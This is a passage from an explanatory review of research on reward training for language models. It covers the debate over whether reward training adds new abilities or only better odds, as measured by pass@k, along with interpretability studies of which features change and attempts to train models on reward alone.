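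### New abilities or better odds?

Low forgetting could also mean that reward training adds little. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models did better when $k$ was large. The base models could already generate the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what reward training can achieve, and that learning from a stronger model's solutions can go beyond that limit.

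A small example shows how the two curves can cross. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and reward training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
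| Base model | 2% | 99% |
| After reward training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it no longer finds a solution that the base model would have found after enough attempts.

Plyusov and colleagues explain part of this loss by the size of the groups. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and 5% of all its answers use an unusual correct method. A group of eight has a 66% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers but not the unusual method. The update then favours the common correct answers, partly at the expense of the unusual ones. The chance is 45% for groups of two, which are often all correct or all incorrect, and 19% for groups of 32, which usually contain the unusual method. When the researchers reduced the weight of groups with many correct answers, pass@256 on maths rose from 64.1 to 70.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.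 The rewards and the group size stayed the same, so at least some of the narrowing can be avoided when learning from reward.

The learning rule also matters. In the path-finding study by Wang and colleagues, policy-gradient training kept reducing the variety of the model's answers even after the model had solved every training problem. Q-learning preserved variety, as long as the model was also rewarded or penalised for individual steps.

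Replies to Yue and colleagues dispute how general the limit is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Yin and colleagues found that reward-trained models stayed ahead of their base models on 90 competition problems for every number of attempts up to 32, though the base models might still overtake them with more attempts. Pass@k can also overstate a base model's reasoning ability, because faulty reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance at least once in hundreds of attempts.

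Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report evidence for both sides. They took 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so it could already solve them before the training. But when they trained another small model for 2,000 more steps after its progress seemed to have stopped, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they ignored answer format in scoring.

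The dispute matters less than it may seem to, because better odds on each step can amount to a new ability on long tasks. As in the maze, a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 82% of attempts. The base model could already take every step, but its successes would have been too rare for anyone to find.

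The leading models of late 2026 go through extensive reward training, and they carry out long software projects and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They don't seem narrow, and a limit measured on small models in 2025 probably doesn't apply to them. But they also have much better pretraining, and their developers publish too little to show how much of their ability came from reward.

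### What changes inside the network

None of these scores measure what happened to the features. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that reward training noticeably changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. Many features could still have changed, since a small adjustment in an early layer can affect everything after it.

Du and colleagues looked at the features directly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these directions. The researchers fitted one dictionary to 13 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saved before, during and after reward training on maths, so that each direction kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest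 in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas and breaks between steps.

To test whether these features mattered, the researchers added their directions to the base model's activations while it was writing:

$$x' = x+\alpha\sum_{f\in S} d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $S$ is the set of strengthened features and $\alpha$ sets the dose. The share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reward training (17.5%). Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. So in this small model, a short period of reward training mainly taught it to present answers that it could already work out. That can't be the whole story for the models that Yin and colleagues trained, whose reasoning errors became rarer.

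Shi and colleagues used a related method to compare base models with their reward-trained and fine-tuned versions. For each feature, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert+\lVert w_{\text{base}}\rVert},$$

where each $w$ is the feature's direction in one of the two models. A value of 0.5 means that they share the feature equally, and a value of 1 that only the trained model has it. Most features were close to 0.5 under both kinds of training, but supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised ones, while reward training largely kept the base model's features. The researchers also found a small set of features that were more active when the reward-trained model solved a problem that the base model had failed. Switching them off made the trained model much worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying them improved the base model.

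Experiments with probes support the same conclusion. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes to detect them from OLMo-2-1B's features at 13 points during reward training. Given one faulty and one sound example, the probes ranked them correctly between 80% and 84% of the time, with no clear improvement as training went on. Another probe could tell early copies of the model from late ones by their features at the final answer, but barely by their features at the reasoning steps. Probes cannot rule out that the model learned to make better use of what it already represented.

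Together, these three studies suggest that reward mostly changes how strongly a language model uses features it already has. That would explain why reward training can be quick and why its effects transfer so widely, but it would also mean that reward does little to help a model that lacks features it didn't learn in pretraining. The studies examined models with at most 7 billion weights, mainly after training on maths, so they provide little evidence about what much longer training does to the largest models.

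### Reward from the first step

Nobody seems to have trained a general-purpose language model from scratch on reward alone. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) want researchers to work towards this but consider it infeasible with an ordinary vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. If only one sequence of ten tokens earned a reward, an untrained model would find it about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that have a small vocabulary and enlarging it gradually.

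Han and colleagues suspect that prediction teaches habits that later reward cannot undo, much as maze agents kept preferences from earlier goals. They tested this in Go on a small board. A network that learned from reward alone won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated strong human players and then learned from reward. It won 92% when a stronger penalty kept the second network close to its imitation stage. The penalty is common in language-model training, but it makes the test less clear. Han and colleagues accept that the two networks could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training.

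Several projects come close to training a language model on reward alone:

- Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, train small language agents "from scratch", but the agents imitate a larger model before they receive any reward.
- *RLP* (2025) introduces a reward objective during pretraining, but only in its last phase.
- Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, reward a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token. The reward itself then comes from predicting text, so this is not a test of what task reward can teach.
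- Ran-Milo and colleagues trained one-layer networks from small random weights on their chain task, and these learned to follow the chains if the training included easy examples.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest case with anything like a language. The researchers trained small two-layer networks on an artificial language with 13 words and a fixed grammar. One network learned by policy gradient alone to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and averaged 96% accuracy over ten runs. Others learned to predict the next token, or to make the same judgements from labels.

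The researchers compared the networks' features with brain scans of 102 adults who were learning the language. The prediction network's features matched the brain activity best, even though the people were learning from feedback on their judgements. The reward-trained network's features showed no significant match. Reward alone was enough to learn the task, but it produced different features than prediction did. However, resemblance to brain activity doesn't measure how useful features are. The task was also easy to learn from reward, because a random guess is right half the time and the network only had to judge sentences, not write them.

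A fuller test would give two identical networks the same texts and tasks. One would learn to predict the texts before receiving any reward, and the other would learn from reward alone. Researchers could then freeze both networks' features and test how well each set supports learning from a new reward. If the reward-only network did worse, they would still have to check that it had received enough reward to learn from.
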